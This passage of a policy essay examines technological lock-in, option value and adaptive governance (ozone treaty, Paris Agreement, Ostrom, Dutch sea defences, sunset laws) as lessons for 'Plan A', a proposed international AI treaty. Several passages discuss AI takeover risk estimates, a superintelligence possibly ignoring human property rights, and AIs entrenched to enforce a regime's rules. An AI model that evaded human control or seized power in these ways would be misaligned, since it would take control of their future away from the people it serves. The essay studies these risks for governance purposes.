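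A coordinator can therefore end lock-in as well as cause it. However, Arthur's model assumes that every customer is small, and governments are large buyers. A single buyer who ordered the first three units in the model would determine which technology wins, and governments are often the first buyers of a new technology.

### Reactors, rockets and keyboards

In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that early choices had locked nuclear power into light-water reactors, which he reported many experts considered inferior to other designs. These reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow down the neutrons, and they provide about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear capacity. Cowan traced their success to the US Navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover needed a reactor small enough for a submarine, and he settled on water as the coolant after also trying liquid sodium. When the government wanted a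 civilian power station quickly, it put Rickover in charge, and his team adapted a reactor they had been designing for an aircraft carrier. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at a loss to win customers. By the time other designs were ready, the industry had so much more experience with light water that they couldn't catch up.

Cowan explains well why light-water reactors won, but it is much harder to show that the world is worse off as a result. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors ran badly late and over budget, while Canada's heavy-water reactors did better. Nobody built enough of any rival to find out how cheap it would have become. The harm from lock-in is often hard to measure because people stop testing the alternatives.

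The Space Shuttle is a clearer mistake, because officials deliberately chose a single route. In the 1970s NASA proposed replacing almost all American rockets with one type of reusable spacecraft, which it suggested could fly up to 60 times a year. The promised low prices depended on flying that often, so the government moved satellites onto the Shuttle, and manufacturers began to close the production lines for older rockets. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. The Air Force disliked depending on it and in 1985 won permission to buy ten large Titan rockets, over NASA's objections.

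Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and no Shuttle flew for 32 months. A Titan rocket exploded in April and a Delta failed in May, so for a while the United States could launch hardly anything large. The Delta was flying again within about four months, but the Hubble telescope, which needed the Shuttle, waited until 1990. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that reliance on the Shuttle had put NASA under constant pressure to fly more often. Relying on one vehicle therefore made a failure more damaging and probably more likely. The country recovered fairly quickly because it had not completely phased out the older rockets.

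The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, and the weakest. The economist Paul David wrote in 1985 that the keyboard, which dates from the 1870s, had survived because typists learned it and offices therefore bought it. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, and a US Navy study in 1944 reported that retraining typists on it soon paid for itself. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* still gives QWERTY and VHS video recorders as cases in which an inferior technology won.

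Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the keyboard evidence in 1990 and found that the Navy's researchers had treated the two groups of typists differently, and that Dvorak had probably been involved. In a 1956 government test, typists needed about 100 hours of practice on the Dvorak keyboard to regain their old speed, and then improved less than QWERTY typists who got extra training. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar case for VHS, whose early tapes could hold a whole film when tapes for its rival Betamax held only an hour.

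Liebowitz and Margolis later separated three situations that people lump together as lock-in. A standard may win by chance and still be as good as any other. People may regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. Or they may keep using something even though a better option is available and worth the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the last as a real failure, and they think it is rare because somebody could usually make money by organising the switch.

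That test is reasonable for keyboards, and it should make people suspicious of stories about superior technologies that unfairly lost out. But it is too narrow for a global plan. Its worst mistakes would probably look sensible at the time, and entrepreneurs can't correct a bad treaty by selling an alternative.

### The arithmetic of several routes

Backing more than one technical route is the simplest protection against a wrong choice. Suppose four routes are each 40 percent likely to work. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, so the chance at least one works is about 87 percent. If a single possible flaw decides the outcome for all four, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 40 percent.

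Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose all four routes depend on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being right, and each route has an 80 percent chance of working if the assumption is right. Each route still has a 40 percent chance of working overall.

| How the four routes are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 87% |
| They share an assumption with an 80% chance of being right | 75% |
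| They share an assumption with a 50% chance of being right | 50% |
| They succeed or fail together | 40% |

The third row shows that adding projects helps little when they have too much in common. Four teams cost about four times as much as one, but in this case they raise the chance of success only from 40 to 50 percent. The Manhattan Project's methods of enriching uranium gave better protection because they relied on different physical processes.

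Plan A would have dozens of companies working on alignment, but they would publish nearly everything, so they could all copy whichever method looked best. This would improve each company's work but reduce the variety of methods being tried. AIs would also do most of the research. If companies trained those AIs in similar ways, the AIs might share a blind spot that affected every method they proposed. A regulator could pay some companies to keep working on less popular methods, though their shareholders and customers probably wouldn't like it.

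Pursuing more than one route helps only if a failed route does no harm outside its own project. Space settlements don't meet this condition if each could destroy the others.

### Option value and the Collingridge dilemma

A government that can't try several routes at once may be able to wait. Suppose it is considering a $100 billion system for monitoring data centres. The system is equally likely to be worth $180 billion or $40 billion, and a year of testing would show which.

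If the government builds now, it has equal chances of gaining $80 billion and losing $60 billion, for an average gain of $10 billion. If it waits a year and builds only after a good result, it gains $80 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $40 billion. The $30 billion difference is the option value, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than that.

If the government could instead dismantle a bad system and recover $90 billion, building now would either gain $80 billion or lose $10 billion, an average gain of $35 billion. Waiting would be only $5 billion better, so the government should start at once if delay would cost more than that. A planner who thinks there is no time to wait therefore has a strong reason to make the first steps easy to undo.

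In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why such choices are hard. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The disagreement between Korinek, who fears acting too late, and Cochrane, who fears acting in ignorance, is an example of what became known as the Collingridge dilemma.

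Leaded petrol shows how a choice can become hard to reverse by the time its harm is clear. American companies began selling it in 1923, when few engines needed it. By the 1970s, when researchers were collecting strong evidence that lead harmed children's brains, most cars on the road had engines designed for it, and the United States took until 1996 to finish removing it from fuel for road vehicles. But ignorance isn't always the main obstacle. Some scientists had warned about exhaust fumes as early as 1925, and officials didn't act even though it would have been easier then.

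Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies that let people notice mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply, even if another choice seems better in theory.

Rapid progress in AI would make his advice harder to follow. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress within a few years, forcing governments to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If that progress took five years, a technology that would normally become entrenched over 20 years would do so in one, before a legislature that needs two years to pass a law could act.

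### Choices that might never wear off

Most lock-in ends eventually, as it did with leaded petrol. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the lock-in from some choices made this century might not end. He guesses that events before 2100 will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

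MacAskill prefers a definition of lock-in based on uncertainty, which he takes from an earlier paper by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues. A feature of society becomes locked in at a given moment if many outcomes were possible before then and only a few are likely afterward. Locked-in choices need not be impossible to reverse, since a dictator could always change his mind but might never want to.

In the past, rulers died, their children disagreed with them, and inventions or foreign armies upset their arrangements. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could weaken each of these sources of change. For example, a dominant government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of military and police robots, and store copies in several places. If later versions began to interpret the rules differently, the government could reload the original and ask it what the rules meant. Two rival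 countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way. Plan A needs a lasting treaty, so its designers might find this attractive, but nobody could correct an unbreakable treaty if it turned out to be wrong.

A regime wouldn't need such powers at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to become secure for 20 more, then for 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the government's risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent in every period, the government has only a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which would take about 10,000 years. If the risk halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the government has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

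*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, finds his case for lasting effects surprisingly strong but objects that he gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will make the future better or worse. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to steer history towards a particular goal, but less of one for someone who wants to avoid irreversible choices, because keeping options open makes sense even if nobody knows which is best. That argument needs only the weaker assumption that people will know more later and use the knowledge at least as well as people today would.

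### Putting off space and making new bodies temporary

In a companion essay from Forethought, MacAskill therefore suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement in space through treaties, national laws or shared norms. The limits could take effect only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He also suggests adding a clause to ordinary space laws now, requiring international agreement for any claim beyond the solar system. Few officials would object, since they don't expect anyone to make such a claim.

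He recommends a sunset clause for new global institutions, so that they expire unless members approve them again. They could expire after 20 years or after a certain amount of computation. The computation limit matters if AIs do most of the thinking, because an AI that works 20 times as fast as a person would do 400 years' worth of work in 20 calendar years.

Governments founded Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements in 1964. They began negotiating permanent agreements in 1969 and brought them into force in 1973. According to Forethought, the interim status helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated. It also gave them a chance to change the terms. The American member began with about 61 percent of the shares and ran the system, but the permanent agreements limited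 any one member to 40 percent of the votes.

Intelsat's members all wanted the satellites to keep working, so none of them gained from letting the talks fail. But when a limit on AI training expires, a country that thinks it can win the race has a reason to leave the agreement. End dates therefore work better for the institutions that write the rules than for the limits themselves, unless the limits stay in force until members agree on a replacement.

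### Permanent shares of the galaxies

Plan A's permanent, tradable rights to galaxies go against much of this advice, and a critic of the epilogue fears that they would permanently extend today's wealth gaps into space.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for why wealth gaps might not close. Today a poor person can get richer by finding a good job or starting a company, but those routes would disappear if AIs did all the work, including founding companies. If everyone also had equally good AI investment advisers, every fortune would grow at the same rate. At 70 percent a year, $10,000 would become about $2 million in ten years, and $1 million would become about $200 million. Both investors would be rich, but the second would still have 100 times as much as the first.

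The critic thinks this would matter even if nobody were poor by present standards. A second mansion adds little to a billionaire's life, but more energy could keep people, or digital minds, alive for longer, and 1,000 galaxies contain about 1,000 times as much energy as one. Someone who owned one galaxy would therefore die much sooner than someone who owned 1,000, because they happened to have less money when AI arrived. The prospect could also do harm beforehand, since people who expect the distribution of wealth to freeze at a certain date have a reason to grab as much as they can before then and to oppose any safety rule that slows them down.

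Giving everyone an equal share at the start might not prevent this. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply and a few buyers ended up with control, although the rigged auctions of 1995 probably did more to create the richest owners. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader doubted that the same would happen with galaxies. So many claims would come onto the market at once that all the money on Earth might buy only a small part of them, and some people would refuse to sell for religious or personal reasons. That might keep ownership of most claims widely spread, but low prices would also help the rich. If a galaxy sold for $10,000, someone with $1 billion could buy 100,000.

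The critic proposes banning people from selling their shares, as many countries ban the sale of organs. Alternatively, governments could distribute space in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light years and deciding on the next 1,000 later. Plan A's space supplement considers a similar scheme, distributing 10 percent of resources immediately, 10 percent after a century and 10 percent after a millennium. Stages seem better than a ban on sales, because governments could correct mistakes from one round in the next, and a ban would block trades that both sides wanted.

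Other readers think the discussion is premature, because a superintelligence might ignore human property rights. If they are right, the epilogue's rules matter much less than whether alignment research succeeds.

### A race can lock things in too

The reply to these worries is that having no plan doesn't keep the future open. Astral Codex Ten says an uncontrolled race could go from a fairly normal world to superintelligence in a year or two, and that the likely result would be "oligarchy or extinction", either of which would be hard to reverse. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, just as nobody in Arthur's model chooses the winning technology.

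The race could also have increasing returns far stronger than those of typewriters or reactors. A company with slightly better AI could use it to speed up its research and extend its lead. MacAskill expects that a small lead in a very rapid takeoff could soon become decisive, and that whoever held it would probably try to protect it. In space, his worry about permanence applies even without a formal allocation. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first can keep them. He estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output.

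On this view, Plan A keeps more options open than a race does. Its ten-year delay would let researchers study human-level AI before anyone built something stronger. Spreading the technology among many companies would make it harder for a small group to impose its values on everyone else. The delay would also leave time for several elections, while a race would last only a year or two.

Astral Codex Ten also concedes that a society which blocks too much technological progress may become so pessimistic that it can hardly recover. This is one reason Plan A aims for a slowdown with rapid growth rather than an indefinite ban.

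The reply is persuasive about the race, but delay doesn't automatically preserve options. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* pointed out that if chip factories keep growing during a freeze, as they would under the stricter Plan S, AI could take off much faster when the freeze ends. He would rather reduce the number of chips and ban research into better ones, so that if the deal broke down, the world would have less compute than before. That would leave more time to react but sacrifice a lot of growth.

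Another reader noticed plausible arguments both for publishing AI research and for guarding it closely. He concluded that people don't yet know which policy is right, so they should prefer plans they can amend, which counts against publication. His reasoning seems right, and it applies to other parts of the plan too.

Institutions built to buy time can also lock in the future. Forethought warns that a single project that built superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government, because its board would decide whom the AI obeyed. Plan A avoids a single project, but two governments would still control the limits, and they would have a strong incentive to renew an arrangement that kept them dominant.

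### What decides between a plan and a race

Whether Plan A is worth its risks depends first on how dangerous the AI race is, so people who disagree about planning often disagree about the danger of AI. Eli Lifland estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 75 percent if the United States races and 28 percent under Plan A. On those numbers, Plan A could add almost 47 percentage points of risk of some other permanent disaster, such as an entrenched dictatorship, and still be no worse than racing. If the race carried only a 20 percent risk of takeover, the plan could remove at most 20 points, and a fairly small chance of lasting misrule would cancel the benefit.

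It also depends on which steps people could reverse and what they would lose by waiting. Both vary so much from step to step in Plan A that a single verdict on the whole plan isn't very useful.

| Step in Plan A | Could people undo it? | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and a limit on AI capability | Mostly, although extra chips would remain | High if a dangerous race is close |
| Publishing AI research | No | Uncertain |
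| Giving AIs the final say over nuclear weapons | Probably not | Moderate, since the deal might collapse first |
| Permanent rights to galaxies | Probably not | Very low |

The argument for buying time is strongest for inspections and limits, which governments could relax if the danger proved smaller than feared, and weakest for the ownership of galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in 2020 that the expansion of the universe puts only about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range each year. Waiting a century to decide who owns them would lose about one 50-millionth of them, provided that countries agreed not to seize any in the meantime.

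## Which institutions can change course as evidence arrives?

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, probably has the best record of any global agreement at changing course as evidence arrives. Its members can tighten limits on the chemicals it covers without another round of ratification, and they did so at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Other designs, from climate pledges to Dutch flood defences, have mixed or more limited records. Rules and institutions with built-in ways of revising them are known as adaptive governance. The designs differ mainly in who may change a rule, on what evidence, and what happens if people can't agree.

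### How the ozone treaty tightens its own limits

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The first version required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s.

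Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets members adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already lists. The secretariat circulates each proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If members can't reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

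The table shows the effect on a rich country that used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, leaving aside a few exemptions for essential uses.

| Rules as they stood in | Allowed in 1994 | Allowed in 1996 | Allowed in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 80 tonnes | 80 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| 1990 | 80 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 0 |
| 1992 | 25 tonnes | 0 | 0 |

Members have never used the vote. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) mentions that a vote on a minor dispute about committee seats would have been the first in the treaty's history. The voting rule may still have encouraged compromise, since a country that held out knew the others could outvote it.

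Expert panels prepare the evidence. One reports on the atmosphere at least every four years. Hundreds of scientists contributed to its latest report, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Another panel studies what could replace each chemical and at what cost. Some of its experts work for companies that make or use the chemicals, so they know which substitutes work, though they may have conflicts of interest.

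Scientists can also check members' reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 an American-led team found that emissions of the gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although members reported almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 most of the increase had gone.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) explains that unusual polar winds enlarged the hole in 2026, after one of the smallest in decades in 2025. Researchers still expect it to recover by the 2070s. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases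 had still been at their 2000 level. A treaty that reacted to each year's hole would have kept reversing course, so it helps that the panels look at long trends.

### What the ozone treaty corrects slowly

Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Companies replaced the ozone-depleting gases partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Members agreed to add HFCs in Kigali in 2016, almost thirty years after the original treaty, and 25 of the 198 members had still not ratified the change by July 2026. The amendment seems to be working anyway, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

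An early assumption has been even harder to correct. The treaty doesn't count feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exclusion to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of feedstocks would escape. A million tonnes of feedstock would release 5,000 tonnes of gas at that rate, but 30,000 tonnes at a rate of 3 percent. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. In 2025, members postponed a decision on feedstocks. The exclusion is part of the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would probably take an amendment.

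Members are also less willing to pay for evidence and help than to set targets. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the treaty's experts estimated that helping developing countries comply in 2027–2029 would cost $1.28 to $1.76 billion. Several rich members thought the estimates were inflated, and in November members settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. At the same meeting, members could not agree on arrangements for new air-monitoring stations.

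An adjustment rule would suit an AI treaty in one respect, because limits on computation become weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a fixed limit allows a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. With an adjustment rule, members could keep lowering the limit without renegotiating the treaty. This would also answer part of the complaint that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions.

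The voting rule would be much harder to copy. The United States and China would probably refuse to join unless each could block adjustments, but that power would let either keep a limit that suited it. American courts might be an obstacle too. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the ozone treaty members' later decisions about exemptions were political commitments that it could not enforce as American law.

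The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. Few companies made CFCs, working substitutes soon became available, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A company that gives up training a stronger AI model has no equally good substitute to sell.

### Climate pledges and five-year reviews

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own climate pledge. Every five years it must submit a new one, which should go further than the last. A "global stocktake", first completed in 2023, measures how far countries' combined progress falls short, but no one can order a country to do more. Negotiators chose this weak structure partly so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval.

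In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from forecasts of 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Falling prices for solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement, though national targets helped create the market for them. Even if countries kept every pledge, warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C, which exceeds their goal of staying well below 2°C. Only about a dozen of the agreement's 195 members met the February 2025 deadline for new pledges, and the United States has withdrawn twice.

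Partial success helps with climate change because each tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage whoever emits it. AI may be different, because if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, pledges from nine out of ten developers might leave most of the danger in place. The Paris method is better suited to AI harms that add up gradually, such as lost jobs or energy use.

### Ostrom's findings and their limits

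Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage things they have to share. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described groups whose own rules had kept them from ruining a common fishery or pasture. Many economists had assumed that only state control or private ownership could prevent this.

In Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best places to fish. In the early 1970s their cooperative began experimenting with rules, and it took about ten years to find a good set. Each September the fishers draw lots for a starting place. They move one place east every day until January, then one place west. Everyone gets the same chance at the best places, and a fisher who finds someone else in his place will complain at once, so enforcement takes little effort.

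Ostrom found that groups managing a shared resource last longer when the people affected can change the rules, monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small. She also found that larger systems can work through several layers of authority. In this arrangement, called polycentric governance, independent centres of decision overlap and adjust to one another. In the 1970s her team compared police forces in American cities and never found a large, centralised force that outperformed smaller forces serving similar neighbourhoods. Larger units did better, though, at specialised work such as running crime laboratories.

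In a 2003 article in *Science*, Thomas Dietz, Ostrom and Paul Stern wrote that such arrangements are easier when people can monitor the resource with little effort, conditions change at a moderate pace, and users know one another and can keep outsiders away. Frontier AI (the most capable systems) meets few of these conditions. A handful of companies and governments could get to know one another, but the technology changes quickly and could harm people who have no part in making the rules.

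Ostrom recommended a polycentric approach to climate change because cities and regions could act before a global treaty was ready. But she warned that strict rules in one place can drive polluters to another, and that some governments would benefit from others' efforts without making any of their own. AI companies could similarly move their data centres to the most permissive country. Séb Krier, who prefers polycentric governance to Plan A, has evidence for his view, but most of it comes from problems that are slower and more local than the ones Plan A is meant to solve.

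### Broad goals, local methods and peer review

In "Learning from Difference" (2008), an article on the European Union, the law professor Charles Sabel and the social scientist Jonathan Zeitlin described a more organised form of trial and error called experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies agree on a broad goal and ways to measure progress. Local bodies choose their own methods but have to report their results, which their peers compare with the results of bodies that tried other methods. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and methods, and the cycle starts again.

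Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Sabel later gave tuna fishing as one of their international examples. In the eastern Pacific, yellowfin tuna often swim beneath dolphins, so crews surround both with a net. In 1986 this killed about 132,000 dolphins. Fishing countries agreed in 1992 to reduce the deaths in stages. From 1993 each large boat that fished this way carried an observer and had a yearly limit on dolphin deaths. Captains could choose how to stay under the limit, but those who reached it had to stop setting nets around dolphins for the rest of the year. A panel that included governments, the industry and environmental groups reviewed the observers' reports, and crews with poor results could learn from those with better ones.

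Dolphin deaths fell from about 15,500 in 1992 to 3,600 in 1993 and under 2,000 by 1998. The new rules were not the only cause, because deaths had already fallen by almost 90 percent before the rules started. The United States had restricted imports of tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, and canneries had begun to sell "dolphin-safe" tuna. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that experimentalism often needs a threat like this to make refusing to cooperate worse than taking part.

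AI companies could use the same cycle to compare methods of testing and guarding their models. But alignment research has no outcome as easy to count as dolphin deaths, and peer review depends on having time to try again after a bad result.

### How rarely regulators plan to revise

American presidents from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton ordered agencies to review their old rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, tried to find out what came of such orders. They looked for programmes that both committed to reconsidering a rule and systematically gathered new evidence for that review, a combination they call planned adaptation.

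Only 5 of the 32 initiatives in the survey qualified. The researchers excluded more than half because they couldn't confirm that the agency had carried them out or changed anything substantial. These included six policies that had promised reviews every two, three or five years. A few agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence. Others, such as the highway safety agency, published studies of their past rules but apparently didn't use them to change those rules. The survey was informal and may have missed some cases, but a success rate of about one in six is a reason not to trust a promise to review a policy later.

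Air pollution regulation is the best example of the five. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on major pollutants every five years, and it later paid for ten years of research on fine particles. The agency first regulated visible smoke and dust, then particles under 10 micrometres across, and then those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles accounts for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all American federal regulation. The agency often missed its five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after campaigners sued.

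In air safety, accidents trigger reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but doesn't write rules. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer and the regulator of resisting the board's advice. The authorities have since adopted over 80 percent of its more than 10,000 recommendations.

All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. McCray and colleagues also noticed that the stronger programmes came from outside pressure, mostly from Congress, and that agencies seldom volunteered. Officials worry about seeming inconsistent, and new rules already take up their budgets. Companies may prefer a stable but poor rule to a better one that upsets their plans, and campaigners may fear fighting richer opponents again at every review.

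Specialists have since tried to extend the idea to newer technologies. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) covers discussions of self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. An independent accident board would also be useful for AI, and it could start work before anyone agreed on the right rules. But it would learn from accidents only after they happened, so people would need other protection against disasters they might not survive.

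### Dutch sea defences and the timing of a trigger

In 2008 a Dutch government commission warned that the sea could rise by 65 centimetres to 1.3 metres by 2100. Building for the worst case immediately might waste billions of euros, but acting only after the sea had risen would be too late. The Netherlands set up its Delta Programme to plan for both possibilities. A commissioner reports to parliament every year, and the government reviews the main strategies every six years.

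The planners use a method called adaptive pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013. They work out how much sea-level rise each measure can handle, what could replace it, and how long the replacement would take. This tells them when to switch. If a barrier works until the sea has risen by L centimetres, a replacement takes T years, and the sea is rising by r centimetres a year, work has to begin when the rise reaches

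L − T × r.

Suppose a barrier can cope with 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and takes 20 years to replace. Work on the replacement should start when the rise reaches 50 centimetres if the sea is rising by half a centimetre a year, but at 30 centimetres if it is rising by 1.5 centimetres a year.

A group of experts watches for signs that the assumptions are changing. In 2017 it pointed to research suggesting that Antarctic ice could melt faster than expected, and the Dutch government started a research programme on sea-level rise in 2019. The first six-year review, completed in 2020, kept the main strategies. The sea hasn't yet crossed a threshold that would force the Dutch to abandon a major strategy, so the hardest step in the method remains untested.

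AI would need much earlier triggers. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at 100 on some scale of ability, and a stronger inspection regime takes two years to build. If ability doubles every year, work has to start when it reaches 25. If it doubles every six months, work has to start at about 6, when the danger would look remote to most people. Preparing the next measure in advance would help more than finding a perfect threshold, because a measure that takes less time to put in place can be triggered later.

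### Laws that expire

Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, with a sunset clause under which 16 of its surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2005 unless renewed. When the deadline arrived, Congress debated the powers and extended them briefly, then made 14 permanent and renewed the other two several times.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed investigators to demand business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. An independent board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Section 215 lapsed for a day when it came up for renewal in June 2015, and Congress then passed a law ending the bulk collection.

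The deadline alone achieved little for more than ten years. It mattered once the public had evidence and enough members of Congress were willing to let the power lapse. A secret programme therefore needs both an expiry date and an independent body with access to the programme. This would apply to Plan A's inspectors, who would see information that most citizens couldn't.

Expiry suits surveillance powers, because inaction restores privacy. It suits limits on AI training much less well, because inaction restarts the race.

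### One body for AI, or many?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare a single global body for AI with several smaller ones. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree and judges it by six criteria.

They find that a central body has two advantages, political power and efficiency. The World Trade Organization has enough influence that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental treaties, by contrast, are fragmented, and the ozone treaty encouraged the use of HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, while other agreements were trying to limit such gases. A central body is also more efficient because poorer countries and charities can't afford to send experts to dozens of meetings.

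Slowness and inflexibility are two drawbacks of centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 percent cut. Negotiations also tend to be slow when a few countries have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know more than governments, and both are true of AI. A central body may also be hard to reform, and its failure affects everything it handles.

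Strict rules from a central body also keep countries out, while rules that every country can accept may achieve little. Cihon and colleagues give the Paris Agreement as an example of the second problem. They suggest that powerful countries might accept at least some agreements if each covered a narrower question.

They think the remaining two criteria could favour either side. When there are many separate bodies, governments and campaigners can choose the forum that suits them. Campaigners left stalled talks and created a new treaty against landmines, but rich countries also moved disputes about patents and copyright to bodies where they had more influence. Coordination is easier within a single institution, but separate bodies sometimes learn to work together. Separate trade agreements eventually grew into the World Trade Organization, though this took decades.

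Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of a central body matter more than whether to centralise, and that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill the gaps before deciding to merge them. This was sensible advice in 2020, but it is harder to accept for anyone who thinks dangerous systems are a few years away, since separate bodies that take decades to coordinate would be too slow. Haste also makes a badly designed central body more likely.

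### Five models for AI

The proposals since then mostly copy an existing institution. A joint laboratory would bring together researchers and compute from several countries, as CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, does for particle physics. Its members could share the costs and the safety research. Stronger versions would bar anyone else from building equally powerful AI. CERN had its first accelerator running by 1957, four years after 12 countries signed its founding agreement. But physicists publish nearly everything they find, and no member expected to use the findings to dominate the others. A laboratory with a monopoly would also have no rivals whose results could reveal its mistakes.

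An inspectorate would leave AI in companies' hands and check that they obey common limits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter form in 2023, in which an international body would certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies itself. Countries could then refuse AI products from places without a certified regulator. The rules for nuclear inspection have been slow to change. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, governments took until 1997 to agree on a model agreement giving inspectors wider powers, and each country could decide whether to accept it.

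A scientific panel would assess the evidence and leave decisions to governments, but it couldn't make anyone act on its findings. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, published its first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn because yearly publication was too slow, and a second full edition came out in February 2026. That is far quicker than the UN's climate panel, which takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment.

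Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that the satellite consortium Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because people would use AGI mainly for commerce. Eleven countries signed Intelsat's interim agreements in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit eight months later. Members owned shares, paid for the satellites and earned a return.

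Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* turns this into a plan. A small group of democracies would found the project, with votes in proportion to shares, and the United States would hold 52 percent. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The author thinks most of the benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly and preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, and wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. The American majority is in tension with the last two aims because it would let one government win any ordinary vote. China would be outside, so the project could also speed up the race that Plan A is meant to end.

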